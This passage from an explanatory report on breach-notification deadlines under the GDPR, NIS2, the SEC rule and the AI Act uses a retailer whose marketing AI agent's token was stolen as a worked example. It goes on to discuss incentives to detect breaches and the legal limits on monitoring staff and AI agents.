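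| Monday 18 January, 10:00 | The supplier emails all its customers about "a security issue affecting some connections" | The retailer has to investigate; it is probably not yet aware |
| Tuesday 19 January, 15:00 | The database's query log shows that someone used the token from an unknown address to copy the records | The retailer is aware and has until Friday at 15:00 |
| Thursday 21 January, 09:00 | The retailer notifies the authority | It meets the deadline with 30 hours left |
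| Thursday 4 February | The retailer sends the authority the remaining details | The GDPR allows information in phases |

An authority might decide that the supplier's email had already made the retailer aware. The deadline would then have been Thursday at 10:00, and the retailer would have met it with an hour to spare. Counting from the first warning is safer, and the first notification does not have to be complete. It should describe the breach and its likely consequences, give the approximate numbers of people and records where possible, name a contact, and explain what the retailer is doing about the breach.

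If the email had gone to a marketing employee who reconnected the agent and told nobody, the retailer could not rely on having been unaware. The EDPB expects controllers to act on any initial alert, and considers that failing to do so may count as a failure to notify if a breach did occur.

The retailer notified the authority 11 days after the theft without missing a deadline. If the supplier had never discovered the intruder and the retailer had never checked its query log, the 72-hour notification period would not have started.

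### NIS2 and the US rule for listed companies

NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive with different deadlines, mainly covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health, banking and digital infrastructure. It usually doesn't cover ordinary retailers, but it may cover a retailer that runs an online marketplace for other sellers, or a supplier that provides cloud services.

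A 2023 rule from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, requires listed companies to disclose material cyber incidents. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The theft of a large retailer's whole customer database might qualify, but one of only 1,000 phone numbers rarely would.

| Rule | What starts the deadline | Time allowed |
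|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The controller becomes aware of a personal-data breach | 72 hours |
| NIS2 | A covered organisation becomes aware of a significant incident | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notification, and a month after that for a final report |
| SEC rule | A listed company decides that an incident is material | Four business days |
| AI Act, high-risk systems only | The supplier or user becomes aware of a serious incident | Usually 15 days |

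The SEC's four-day deadline starts when a company decides that an incident is material, which can be long after the company discovers it. If a listed US retailer discovered a theft on 19 January and decided on Monday 25 January that it was material, it would have until Friday 29 January to report it. To prevent companies from putting off the decision, the SEC requires them to make it "without unreasonable delay".

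In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR's notification deadline from 72 to 96 hours and requiring notification only when a breach is likely to put people at high risk. These proposals and others for NIS2 were still under negotiation when the AI Act amendments took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Whether the deadlines reward not looking

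All of these deadlines depend on what a company knows, so they can seem to reward companies for not knowing about breaches. A retailer that searches its logs may find a breach it has to report, while a competitor that keeps no logs would not find one to report.

The GDPR relies on its separate duty of security to address breaches that go undetected. The EDPB treats the ability to detect and report a breach promptly as essential to that duty, and notes that an authority can penalise both inadequate security and a failure to notify. Failing to notify can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover. Starting the notification deadline at the moment of the breach would not solve the problem, because Salesloft would have missed a 72-hour deadline by almost five months, and even a company with good detection could break the law without knowing it.

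Britain's data protection regulator applied the security duty in this way in 2020, when it fined the hotel group Marriott £18.4 million over an intrusion that began in 2014 and went undetected until 2018. The failures it identified included too little monitoring of databases and privileged accounts. But Marriott had found and reported the breach itself, so the case does not show that a company that never looks for breaches will face the same penalty.

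Whether the retailer saves money by not looking for breaches depends largely on how likely a breach is to be exposed anyway. Suppose reporting a breach costs the retailer €50,000. If an outsider exposed the breach, the retailer would pay that plus a €300,000 fine for having no means of detection, or €350,000 in total. Counting only these costs, not looking is cheaper on average if the chance of exposure is below one in seven, because 350,000 ÷ 7 = 50,000. A longer intrusion also does more damage, but much of it falls on customers, so the retailer may not take it fully into account.

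The security duty therefore answers the objection in principle but only partly in practice. Authorities can inspect a company before anyone reports a breach, but they cannot inspect every mid-sized retailer. The GDPR does not specify how long to keep logs or what share of breaches a company should detect. The AI Act's logging rule is stronger in one respect because it applies whether or not anyone knows of an incident, but it will rarely cover marketing AI.

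A company that looks for compromises gains some legal protection. If the retailer missed a theft, it could show the authority its log reviews, planted tests and past searches as evidence that its measures were appropriate, while a competitor without logs would have little evidence to offer.

### Legal limits on monitoring

The law also limits how much a company can monitor. The GDPR's data minimisation principle allows an organisation to use only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and a related rule limits how long it can keep that data. Under the GDPR, network security is a legitimate purpose if the monitoring is necessary and proportionate. The retailer would therefore find it easier to justify keeping 15 months of times and tool names than 15 months of shoppers' messages.

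Employees have rights too. The EDPB notes that a log entry may be the personal data of whoever started the action, so a copywriter's requests to her AI assistant may be her personal data. In 2017, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of a Romanian sales employee whose employer had monitored a messaging account he used to answer customers. It found that the national courts had not properly examined whether the employer had told him about the monitoring in advance. The retailer should therefore tell its staff what it logs, why, and who can read it. In some countries, it may also need to consult employee representatives or reach an agreement with them.

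A monitoring tool can itself be a high-risk AI system if it is meant to evaluate employees' behaviour, since Annex III covers that use. From December 2027, an employer using such a tool would have to inform the affected workers and their representatives, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* summary. A tool that only looks for stolen tokens is unlikely to be high-risk.

Privacy law or a contract may require the retailer to keep customers' messages confidential. For example, a business customer might have sent the lead-handling agent its unpublished plans for a new hotel. Before the retailer gives a year of transcripts to an outside investigator or an AI tool, it has to check that the law and its contracts allow this.

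Trellix surveyed 600 security chiefs at companies with more than 1,000 employees in several regions. The most common barrier to detecting insider incidents, named by 46%, was privacy, legal and compliance limits on monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*. An independent agency conducted the survey in August and September 2026, the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported, and Trellix published the results in October. Trellix sells security products, so it benefits if companies worry about gaps in their detection.

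The 46% figure may not apply to marketing AI because the survey covered insider incidents, which include careless or malicious acts by employees as well as incidents involving AI agents. Investigating an employee usually raises more privacy questions than checking which tools an agent called. The figure also does not measure how often the law prevented monitoring, since some respondents may have been unsure what the law allowed. In the same survey, 63% said they could not see well enough how employees used AI tools, a problem that can also have technical causes.

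Many of the retailer's checks, such as comparing customer lookups with enquiries, do not require reading messages. They still involve some personal data, but much less than reading transcripts. If analysts opened messages only after an alert, monitoring would be easier to justify, but the retailer would miss some attacks that are visible only in the text.
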